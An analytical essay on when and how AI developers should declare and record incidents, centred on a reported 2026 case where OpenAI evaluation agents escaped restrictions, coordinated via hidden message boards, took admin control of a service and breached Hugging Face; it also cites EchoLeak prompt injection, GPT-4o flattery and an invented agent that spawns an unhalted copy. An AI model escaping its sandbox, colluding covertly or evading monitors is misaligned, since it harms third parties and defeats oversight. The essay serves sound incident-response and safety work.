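The arithmetic most strongly supports a quick check. If a 15-minute check can clear 900 of the 990 harmless halts at the company with 1,000 halts and 10 real incidents, the checks take 250 hours and declaring the remaining 100 halts takes another 200. Those 450 hours are less than a quarter of the total for either policy in the table. This works only if a 15-minute delay does little harm and the check rarely clears a real incident. The check also needs a time limit, or an engineer who can't decide will keep checking. OpenAI's 30-minute rule on pausing runs has the right form. With such a limit, staff must declare an incident by a short deadline unless they can show that nothing happened.

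Better monitors would raise *p* without delaying anyone. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the detection rules that security centres use, found that some designs create much more work for analysts. These include rules that detect a stand-in for the harmful act, don't limit repeated alerts, or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. The study also showed that better design principles could reduce a centre's workload while keeping its coverage. An AI developer could similarly have its monitor report one agent's 50 blocked attempts to reach an address as a single alert.

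For behaviour that never stops entirely, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution. They warn that escalation loses its meaning if the conditions for it are always met. Under this approach, the company with 10,000 paused sessions would count them and declare one incident if the count suddenly doubled.

### The provisional record

The main compromise is a provisional record that software opens as soon as the system is halted. The software enters the time, the job, and the person or control that stopped it, then assigns the record to someone on call. That person must either confirm the incident, which starts the full response, or downgrade it and give a reason.

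This removes much of the time lost to a needless declaration. If reading and downgrading a record takes three minutes, *c* falls from 2 hours to 0.05 and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.025%, or one real incident in 4,000 halts. The company with 10,000 halts would then spend 500 hours a year on its records, compared with 2,000 for waiting. The saving is real only if opening the record also secures the evidence and blocks a restart, because a provisional record that does neither leaves most of the damage from a late declaration in place.

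The first entry contains only what the software logged, which addresses the complaint that early accounts are inaccurate. Engineers can continue the repair while one person checks whether there was an incident.

The volume of records remains a problem. Ten thousand a year is 27 a day, and people may stop reading them just as they stop reading alerts. Grouping similar halts would help, but whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Records can also stay provisional indefinitely if nobody wants to decide. Having a provisional record become a declared incident by default when its time runs out would fix this.

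It is harder to prevent people from abusing the downgrade. A manager who wants to protect a release date can write "false alarm" and close the record within a minute. There seems to be no published evidence on how often this happens. Requiring a specific reason would make abuse more difficult, and the categories from the Illinois study are a useful start. The monitor may have been wrong, or it may have correctly detected something permitted, such as an authorised test. The system may have tried something forbidden and failed, in which case the company should keep the record as a near miss. If nobody can explain the halt, the record should stay open.

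The reason for a downgrade should also include evidence that someone else can check. In the Illinois data, the most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the centre's staff had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. A one-line note would have made the investigation unnecessary. At an AI company, "it was one of our tests" will often be true, as it was for many of OpenAI's thousand alerts, so it is also a convenient excuse. Anyone who makes a downgrade on those grounds should name the test and the person who ran it.

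When a person ordered the halt, someone outside the team could approve each downgrade, since such halts are few and more likely to matter. For automatic pauses, an auditor could recheck a sample, but a small sample is weak protection. An auditor who rechecks one downgrade in ten has about a 41% chance of catching at least one of five improper ones. The auditor would do better to concentrate on teams that downgrade far more often than others doing similar work. If reviewers are too suspicious, though, engineers will confirm trivial incidents to avoid arguing over every downgrade, and responders will be as busy as before.

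Whatever the reason for a downgrade, the company should keep the original entry and let anyone reopen it. The owner of an outside server may not notice the damage until weeks later, and the record of a halt that looked harmless may be the quickest way to find out which agent caused it.

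## What OpenAI's 2026 incident shows about late declaration

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an awkward case for both views. OpenAI's staff investigated a warning about the company's agents two weeks before the breach and opened an incident record five days before it, yet they did not learn what the agents had done until 20 July. The most detailed account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which includes a table of events timed to the minute in UTC. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI set for their investigation. OpenAI's own account is the only one that covers what its staff knew and decided before 7 July.

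### Nine weeks of signals and decisions

On 26 May, agents in OpenAI's research environment accessed the internet, which their tasks did not allow. Around that time, an internal team saw some of this access and also saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The board was inside a service that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

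On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the agents' activity continued for another week.

Heavy use by the agents brought the package service down late on 4 July. The next day another alert led responders to evidence of unauthorised administrator-level control of the service. They opened a security incident at 19:50, and later that day OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

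Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face dates the first action against its systems to 02:28 on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team cut off network access. OpenAI dates the start of the compromise to 11 July. During the compromise, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

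Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert that staff later connected to the same evaluation, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

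The shutdown took longer still. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that model's family was shut down, but OpenAI also says it stopped training and using the main model on 25 July. It does not explain the difference between the two dates. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family.

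| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team's observation, about 26 May | Opening of the record, 5 July | About 40 days |
| Alert, 27 June | Opening of the record, 5 July | 8 days |
| Alert, 27 June | First compromise of Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Opening of the record, 5 July, 19:50 | Restart of evaluations, 7 July | 28 to 52 hours |
| Opening of the record, 5 July, 19:50 | First compromise of Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | 5 days 9 hours |
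| First compromise of Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Next alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | First runs stopped, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First runs stopped, 19 July | Last checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, puts the time between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation at roughly ten days, though it was nine according to OpenAI's dates.

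The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, the second on the Independence Day weekend. The alert of 19 July arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Thin staffing could explain some of the delay, although OpenAI doesn't mention it. The agents compromised Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its own alerting. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal will now page a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

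### The alert of 27 June

The team that had seen the message board in May knew about it, as did the responders who investigated on 27 June. Yet by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 July, eight days after that investigation, did not know the board existed and did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

A record opened in June would plausibly have passed the knowledge on, though this is an inference and OpenAI does not claim it. A declared incident has an incident lead, who would probably have heard when the same service failed a week later. Even without a lead, a search of recent incidents for the service's name would have found the record. But responders normally leave some note of an alert they have investigated, and OpenAI does not say whether these responders did. If they did, the leaders either did not look for the note or did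 not see why it mattered, and they could have overlooked a formal record too.

A declaration deadline that starts at a halt would not have applied in June, because nobody halted anything. If the deadline also started when a person began to review an alert, staff would have had to open a record that weekend. They might still have downgraded it at once. Evaluations of hacking skills often set off security alerts, so staff may have thought that tracing the alert to one explained it. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons. The alert did come from one of its tests, but downgrading the record for that reason would have been wrong, because the test did not permit agents to exchange messages or move through the network. The responders would have noticed this only if the procedure had required them to check what the test allowed.

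People who prefer to confirm an incident before declaring it can fairly say their policy didn't fail here either. The June responders had made the brief check it requires. They had identified the evaluation and the behaviour. The behaviour broke the restrictions on the agents, which is enough for an incident under the NIST definition. Either policy, properly followed, should have produced a record on 27 June.

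The decision that OpenAI reports was whether to stop the evaluation, not whether to declare an incident. Stopping an evaluation delays research, so staff have a reason to want strong evidence first. Opening a record is much less disruptive and needs less evidence. If a company treats the two as one decision, staff who let a run continue also leave the event unrecorded. That may be what happened in June, though OpenAI's account is too brief to confirm it. Companies can fix this by letting staff declare an incident while the system is still running and having them write down why they have not stopped it.

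Declaring an incident and stopping the evaluation on 27 June, the day of the alert, would have cut short about a week of activity, but the agents had already gained administrator access to the package service the day before. It also would not have changed the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the internet access existed. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model. To address that, someone would have had to tell the people in charge of training, and an incident record that listed the model as an affected system would have given them a reason to investigate.

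OpenAI published two documents on 26 August that differ slightly on the early signals. The technical report acknowledges that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". Neither claims as much as the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might have prevented the breach, but OpenAI's response on 5 July shows that this is not certain. The company's first public statement, on 21 July, disclosed less than the August documents. It presented preliminary findings and credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity, but did not mention the team's observation in May, the June alert or the record of 5 July (OpenAI, 2026).

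Opening a record in June would have taken a few staff hours at most. The effect of finding out late is harder to measure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of deployment-focused training and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links the new measures to both the incident and the hacking skills of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model. Some of this disruption would therefore have happened anyway, but even a small share of it would amount to far more than a few staff hours.

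### The record of 5 July

On 5 July OpenAI did roughly what supporters of a short deadline ask for. Responders opened a record within about a day of the service failing and had a rebuilt service running within another six hours. Even so, the worst harm began five days later. Requiring them to open the record by Sunday morning instead of Sunday afternoon would have made no obvious difference.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI opened a *security* incident about a compromised service, and the measures it lists from those two days all concern that service. Staff removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuild wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. OpenAI lists no measure directed at the models, even though they had caused the damage and were about to use the service again.

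OpenAI's procedures may have encouraged this split. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May, two days after the agents first reached the internet. An agent that breaks into its developer's own systems falls under both plans. OpenAI acknowledged in August that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories. It does not say which plan the responders used on 5 July, but their actions look like a competent response to an ordinary security breach.

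The scope was narrow partly because the handover was poor. The leaders could not include a message board they didn't know about, so the lack of an escalation in June limited what a record made promptly in July could achieve. The best argument for a deadline in this case is that an early record helps people handle the incident it describes and work out the scope of the next one.

Evaluations resumed between 28 and 52 hours after the record was opened, and agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. Staff had closed the route they had found, but the agents used a different one. The Google Home team made a similar mistake in 2017 when it resumed a release after relieving the symptom. OpenAI's diagnosis correctly explained how the agents had taken over the service, but not why they kept trying to get out.

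OpenAI does not name anyone who approved the restart or give the conditions for it. According to its timeline, the rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses at 12:56 on 6 July, before the evaluations resumed. OpenAI does not say what made the attempts or whether anyone noticed them at the time. If staff had checked for repeat attempts before approving a restart, they might have caught these and had a reason to wait.

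A restart condition could also have required better monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning. It ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert for eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July. Turning the monitors on might have slowed the restart a little, but it would have given staff a chance to see whether the repair had worked.

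It's unclear whether the record of 5 July was still open on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. An incident lead with an open question about agents reaching the internet would have had good reason to check OpenAI's own evaluations that day. OpenAI instead enquired as a possible victim, and found its connection to the attack four days later through a list of stolen credentials.

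The incident shows that a company can meet a strict declaration deadline and still restart the system too soon. One failure isn't enough to estimate how often a prompt record prevents harm, and companies have little reason to publish the cases in which nothing further happened.

### Thirty minutes to pause, no limit on declaring

OpenAI's August documents explain how its two 30-minute limits work. The first is a goal for notifying security and research staff, counted from when the monitors that read models' reasoning flag concerning activity. The second applies to the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. If a false positive isn't ruled out within 30 minutes of the page, the run must be paused. The paged staff may also end the experiment, and OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

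Together, the limits allow up to an hour between the monitor's finding and the pause. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by 13:03 instead of 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems and created a new administrator account, so the rule could have prevented damage. But the alert that day came from a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring reasoning and does not say whether it covers alerts from other tools.

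The rule's effect on 27 June would have depended on the meaning of "false positive". The alert was accurate because the suspicious activity had taken place, so on a strict reading staff would have had to pause the evaluation. But a tired responder might call an alert false once it has an innocent-sounding explanation, such as "this is our hacking evaluation". The rule would be safer if it required staff to show that the activity was *permitted*. Even then, it would have applied only if someone had rated the June alert severe enough to page someone.

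The revised AI Safety Incident Response Plan is meant to make such ratings more consistent. OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model pursuing something its developer did not intend), with escalation triggers graded by severity. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both match what the responders found on 27 June, and the first also matches the internet access in May. OpenAI chose the examples after the incident, so the match is expected, but the same signals should now reach more senior people.

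OpenAI's plan will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration. Clear authority over restoration would address the weakness of 7 July most directly, provided whoever approves a restart has seen the earlier alerts. Much of this was still only planned in August, when OpenAI described the triggers as under development.

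None of these documents sets a deadline for declaring an incident. The technical report and the accompanying article set times for notifying staff and pausing activity. According to the May framework, the response plan contains procedures for judging whether an event qualifies as an incident and how severe it is, but the only deadlines the framework mentions are for reporting to authorities. OpenAI is also assigning rights to make certain decisions, and its list of them, which is not exhaustive, doesn't include declaring an incident. The internal plan may set a deadline that OpenAI has not made public. Under the published rules, staff could pause a run within the required half hour and not record the incident until the following week.

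This gap matters more when staff decide not to pause a run, as in June, than when they pause it and the people who can approve a restart insist on a written record. A responder who concludes that an alert is false has met the 30-minute rule and, so far as the published documents show, doesn't have to tell anyone else. On 5 July, the leaders lacked a short record of that conclusion and the evidence for it.

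### Changes since August

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to Business Today, the company later reported that it had replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach.

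It is unclear which event OpenAI counted the 30 hours from. Agents had regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, about 77 hours before the first compromise of Hugging Face, but an escape late on 9 July, which the technical report also describes, fits the replay better. If OpenAI counted from that escape, the published figures do not show whether the system would have flagged the internet access almost two days earlier.

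The replay may also have been an easy test because, during its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the replayed system included those improvements, its success is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar behaviour. A page also helps only if staff act on it. An alert reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, fourteen days before the breach, and they let the evaluation continue.

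The incident of 20 September gave a better idea of how the new arrangements work. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, a great improvement on July, when the agents' renewed internet access went unnoticed for more than a week. But OpenAI was again slow to decide to stop the run. Going by Mediafax's figure, the human review lasted about two hours, when the rule allows 30 minutes. OpenAI applies the rule only to the most severe alerts, and it is not clear that this was one, although OpenAI itself gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe case.

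OpenAI has also changed how it reports such events to the public. In September it confirmed its part in an incident involving a German wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (The Next Web) quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems misbehave. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known of the incident for weeks. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company published the framework in the middle of the month and disclosed six more incidents with it. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under the framework.

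The framework mainly covers disclosure, but it could also help with a problem that began in May. A team that sees an agent on a forbidden network now has senior leaders to tell. If the team reports on a Friday, it also needs to know the leaders' deadline for deciding whether to investigate.

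## What an AI incident record should contain

The people who led OpenAI's response on 5 July 2026 lacked facts that their colleagues already had. A few lines written after the June alert could have given them those facts, if the lines covered both the fault and the decision to let the evaluation continue. The published lists of what to record would hardly have prompted anyone to record that decision, because they cover the AI system and the harm in detail but include very little about what people decided during the response.

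### What the published lists cover

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most thorough list of what to record for AI agents. It starts with the possible causes of an incident and identifies the evidence that would reveal each one. Some causes lie in the system, such as its training data or its scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Others lie in the context, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden instructions. The agent may also make a cognitive error, the paper's term for a visible flaw in how it observes, interprets, decides or acts. The term does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

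An investigator needs a log of what the agent read to detect hidden instructions, and a log of changes to detect a faulty update. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that a report include the exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, redacted activity logs and a description of every tool. Developers should keep the more sensitive material for investigators who request it, including the complete logs and details of how the agent gained access to each tool.

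EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates why an incident record should include logs. A malicious email containing hidden commands could make the assistant disclose confidential data. The public notices describe what happened, but without the logs an outsider can't tell whether the model mistook the commands for a user's request or identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two failures need different repairs.

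This list is designed for finding causes and has no entries for the harm or the response. The report form that Sidhu and colleagues propose covers harm much better, with fields for who suffered, how, how many people and at what cost. The reporter marks each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. But the form is for reports to an outside body about systems already in use, so it fits a halted training run badly. It has no field for the halt, the decisions, the location of the evidence or the notifications. The "end date" is the day the system returned to normal, but the form doesn't record who allowed it to return.

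The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework concentrates on how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. The reporter also chooses between categories of cause, such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error, which help researchers compare incidents between countries. Nothing in their comparison suggests that the framework covers decisions made during the response.

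Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show they comply with the AI Act. Ezell and colleagues quote the code's third draft, which required an account of the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident. The final version of July 2025 keeps both. It also covers the dates, the harm, the model, any related near misses, and what the developer has done or plans to do in response. It doesn't require the reasons for those steps or the name of the person who approved a restart.

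California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has the shortest list, with four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The last item is valuable because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The four items are quick to complete, but none would help an engineer find the cause.

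| | Ezell and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Timestamps in logs | Start, detection, end | Start, end | One date |
| Time of the halt | No | No | No | No |
| Model | Exact version | Name and version | Model involved | No |
| Tools and permissions | Yes | Optional description | No | No |
| Events | Activity logs | Description | Chain of events | Short statement |
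| Harm | No | Yes | Yes | Only as a reason the event qualifies |
| Cause | Evidence for testing causes | Suspected factors | Root cause analysis | No |
| Response | No | No | Steps taken or planned | No |
| Restart approval | No | No | No | No |

Most of these gaps are reasonable in a form for regulators or researchers, who don't run the response. The gaps matter when a company uses such a form as its internal record.

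### One combined list

A company's own record needs most of what these lists contain, plus the halt, the decisions and the restart, and it has to be usable within minutes. Sidhu and colleagues recommend limiting an initial report to what the reporter can reasonably provide and leaving detailed technical information for later reports. The table applies the same idea to an internal record.

| Field | First entry, within minutes | Added over hours or days |
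|---|---|---|
| Times | Alert, halt, declaration | Start and end of the activity |
| Stop | Who or what stopped the system | How staff checked that it had stopped |
| System | Job number | Exact version, settings, tools, permissions, recent changes |
| Actions | What people or monitors saw | Full sequence, systems touched, what the task allowed |
| Harm | Anything already plain, or "unknown" | Known harm, possible harm, who could confirm it |
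| Evidence | Instruction to keep everything | Location of each item and who may open it |
| Decisions | The halt, and anything left running | Each later decision and its reason |
| Notifications | Anyone already told | Who told whom, when and what |
| Restart | Name of the person who must approve it | Requests, conditions, approval or refusal |
| Corrections | None yet | Old statement, new statement, evidence, date |

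The three times in the first row let anyone work out how long each step took. The end of an incident is harder to define. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's reporting form could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm ceased. These may be days apart after an emergency stop, so it is better to record separate times for the end of the agent's activity, the end of the harm and the restart.

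The record should also explain what "stopped" means, because OpenAI found one more checkpoint to shut down days after its staff had reported the work stopped. It should list what someone checked, including the model's output, the program, the agent's credentials and any other copies. The check is more convincing if it doesn't rely only on the tool that issued the stop.

An incident record should include the exact version of the system, so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system and run it again. The product name is not enough. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and a record that named only GPT-4o would not distinguish the model before the update from the model after it. OpenAI explained that changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination. The record should therefore also include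 recent changes to the scaffolding and permissions, even those that seem harmless.

Permissions often determine how much damage an agent can do. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. They also want developers to keep details of how an agent gained access to a tool, since it might use the developer's credentials, the user's, or an account it created itself. A team that has just stopped an agent needs those details to know which credentials to revoke.

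The account of the agent's actions should leave out explanations. On Sidhu and colleagues' form, reporters describe observable behaviour in one part and suspected causes in another. The account should include failed attempts, because they may show what the agent would do with more access. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. Ezell and colleagues consider this text useful evidence, but warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced the agent's actions. An engineer can quote it in the record, labelled as the model's output, without treating it as the established motive.

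Along with the AI system's actions, the record needs a sentence on what the task allowed, so that readers can recognise a violation even when the alert came from one of the company's own tests, as it did on 27 June.

The record should list known harm and possible harm separately, because a team usually learns about damage to its own systems before damage elsewhere. The entry for possible harm lists what the agent could have reached and who could confirm what it did there. Writing "unknown" is more useful than leaving an entry blank, because a blank could mean that nobody looked or that somebody looked and found nothing.

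The record should list where the evidence is held. This helps later investigators find it, and shows what is missing while there may still be time to copy it. The record should not include the logs themselves, since they can contain passwords and personal data that most of its readers don't need to see.

The published lists neglect decisions more than any other field. Each entry should record who made the decision, when, what they knew and why they chose as they did. A decision not to stop a system is easy to leave out because nothing happens as a result, but it is the one the next shift most needs to know about. The entry should also include what would change the decision, such as a second alert of the same kind, so that a colleague can act without first finding whoever wrote it.

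An incident record should include what each notification said as well as its date. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face twice in July, but gave it information about the attack only the second time. An entry that read "contacted Hugging Face" would not show that difference.

The restart entry records what the approver relied on, so others can check whether the approver had seen the earlier alerts. A refusal to restart the system is worth recording for the same reason as a decision not to stop it. Without a record of the refusal, a team turned down by one manager can ask another who doesn't know about the first request.

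A link to earlier events would also help. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a chapter on activity before the break-in, but putting that history together took an investigation. The EU code's item on near misses serves a similar purpose, if someone recorded the near misses at the time.

The cause doesn't belong in the first entry. Sidhu and colleagues require suspected contributing factors even in an initial report, although the reporter can select "unknown". But in an internal record, an early guess can do damage, as the wrong diagnosis did at Google in 2017. If an engineer has a theory that colleagues need at once, the record can include it, labeled as a theory, with the engineer's name and the test that would disprove it.

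### An invented record

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent to repair failed builds in one internal code repository. The task allows the agent only to read and change that repository and to install packages from an internal store. On a Tuesday afternoon, an engineer stops the agent. All names and times are invented, and times are in UTC.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tue 14:16 | **First entry.** Okafor, the engineer on call, stopped job 7731 (coding agent) at 14:07 through the control service. A monitor sent the alert at 13:58 and Okafor opened it at 14:03. The agent had read a file of passwords outside its repository. Use of the passwords: unknown. Harm: unknown. Lindqvist declares an incident and is the incident lead. Nobody is to delete logs or change the machine. Moreau must approve any restart. Next update by 15:00. |
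| Tue 14:34 | **Check of the stop.** Job 7731 has had no model output since 14:07. Okafor found a second copy of the agent, job 7732, which job 7731 had started at 13:40. He stopped it at 14:29. Both programs have ended. |
| Tue 14:58 | **System.** Model checkpoint 212, scaffolding version 3.8.1, temperature 0.7, seed 40417. Tools: command line, repository access, package installer. Version 3.8.1, installed on Monday, lets the agent read the whole disk. Version 3.8.0 did not. |
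| Tue 15:20 | **Decision not to stop.** Lindqvist leaves eleven other jobs on version 3.8.1 running because their machines hold no password files. She will stop them if any of them reads a file outside its repository. |
| Tue 16:40 | **Actions and harm.** The agent logged in to an internal test database at 14:01 and read 212 rows of made-up customer data. It did not log in to any outside system. Known harm: none. Possible harm: use of the other passwords. Evidence: logs and a copy of the disk in evidence folder 0412, open to the incident team. |
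| Tue 16:55 | **Notification.** Lindqvist told the database's owner and the security duty officer at 16:45. The duty officer has cancelled every password in the file. |
| Wed 10:20 | **Correction to Tue 16:40.** "It did not log in to any outside system" is wrong. Job 7732 read the password file at 13:43 and logged in to a supplier's server at 13:44. Okafor had searched the logs for job 7731 only. Possible harm now includes the supplier's files. The check behind Tuesday's decision at 15:20 also missed second copies, so Lindqvist stopped the eleven other jobs at 10:12. |
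| Wed 10:45 | **Notification.** Lindqvist telephoned the supplier's security contact, gave the time of the login and the account used, and asked the supplier to keep its logs. |
| Wed 11:30 | **Restart request.** Haddad, who leads the build team, asks to restart job 7731 because the password file is gone. |
| Wed 12:10 | **Restart refused.** Moreau: removing one file does not limit what the agent can read, and nobody has explained why the monitor missed job 7732. Conditions: return to version 3.8.0, a monitor test that includes second copies, and the supplier's account of the login. Next review Thu 15:00. |

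The first entry appears nine minutes after the halt and 13 minutes after Okafor began reviewing the alert. Every fact in it was available at 14:07 except the declaration and the name of the incident lead. The entry would have been just as accurate if the agent had turned out to be harmless.

Checking whether the agent had stopped took longer, and it revealed that a copy had kept running for 22 minutes after the "halt". Anyone who relied on the first entry alone would have missed this. The entry was still accurate, because it named the job that Okafor had stopped and didn't claim that he had stopped everything.

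By Wednesday the record shows how the agent was able to read the password file, but not why it used the passwords, which may take weeks to investigate. Moreau can still decide sensibly about the restart, because the conditions depend on what the agent can access and what the monitor can detect.

### Why corrections never overwrite

If Lindqvist had replaced the mistaken sentence with the right one on Wednesday, the record would have been accurate, but it would have made it seem that she knew about a break-in at a supplier on Tuesday afternoon and waited until the next day to telephone. Nobody can judge the decisions fairly without both the old sentence, which shows what she believed, and the correction, which shows when she learned otherwise.

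A dated correction, unlike overwritten text, also prompts people to look for what else needs repair. Somebody has to review each decision that relied on the false statement, as Lindqvist did with the eleven other jobs, and consider everyone who has already received it.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its account of how long the July break-in lasted. The actions the company recovered cover about four and a half days, but the agents were inside its infrastructure for only about two and a half. The summary in Hugging Face's technical timeline now gives the shorter period for the company's infrastructure and exact start and end times for the about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face made the change in the public repository that holds its blog, where readers can compare the two versions.

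Other people had already used the shorter figure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* places all 17,600 actions within two and a half days. That is about 7,000 actions a day, but the true average was about 3,900. A defender who used the higher rate to plan for a similar attack would overestimate its speed by about 80%. A company that searched only two and a half days of its logs would miss the early stages, when the agents were using other services to reach Hugging Face.

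When an exact figure isn't available, early entries should give a limit, such as "at least one server" or "no later than 13:44". In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had recorded "more than 17,000" events, which needed no correction when the total was later put at about 17,600.

Frequent corrections can make a record hard to follow. The incident lead can solve this by rewriting a short summary at the top as facts change, while keeping the dated entries below it intact. Sidhu and colleagues use a similar structure for reports to outside bodies, in which a common identifier links the initial, follow-up and final versions and the system timestamps each one on submission.

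The only good reason to remove text from an incident record is that it contains sensitive information, such as a live password or a customer's medical details that somebody pasted in a hurry. The incident lead should remove this information at once and add a dated note of what kind of information it was, who removed it and where any protected copy is.

### Records that can end up in court

The strongest objection to a detailed record is that people outside the company may read it. A customer who sues after an incident can ask a court for internal documents, and a regulator can demand them. An entry recording Lindqvist's decision to leave eleven jobs running, for example, could become central to a case against her employer. Ezell and colleagues note that organisations are unsure about their liability when they document incidents and share the results, and that this discourages full reporting.

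Companies often have lawyers run the investigation. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. If the lawyers hire the investigators and receive their findings, the company can argue that the findings are protected. Companies have good reasons to do this, since staff may speak more freely to a lawyer, and the company needs somewhere to discuss whether it broke the law without creating evidence that could be used against it.

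The protection covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide the time of a halt by telling its lawyer about it. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same document without a lawsuit. Staff write an ordinary incident record because they need it to run the response, so it is even harder to present as legal work.

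Sending everything through lawyers also makes the incident harder to handle, because the engineer on the next shift and the person deciding on a restart need to read the findings. If lawyers restrict a report to protect it, the company may repeat OpenAI's problem of 5 July.

The incident record is better kept separate from legal advice. The record holds the times, versions, actions, decisions and reasons, and everyone in the response can read it. Advice on liability and legal requirements goes in a second file that a lawyer controls. Lawyers can also teach staff to write facts in the incident record, such as "The agent read the password file at 13:57", rather than legal conclusions, such as "We were negligent to install version 3.8.1". An engineer can't reliably draw a legal conclusion an hour into an incident.

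This doesn't remove the exposure. A plain statement that a manager knew about an alert and left a system running may hurt the company more than any legal opinion. But leaving it out is also risky, because logs and messages may still show that the manager knew, and there would be no record from the time of a sensible reason. Lindqvist would be worse off without her 15:20 entry. Although it turned out to rest on an incomplete check, it shows that she considered the danger and set a condition for changing her mind.

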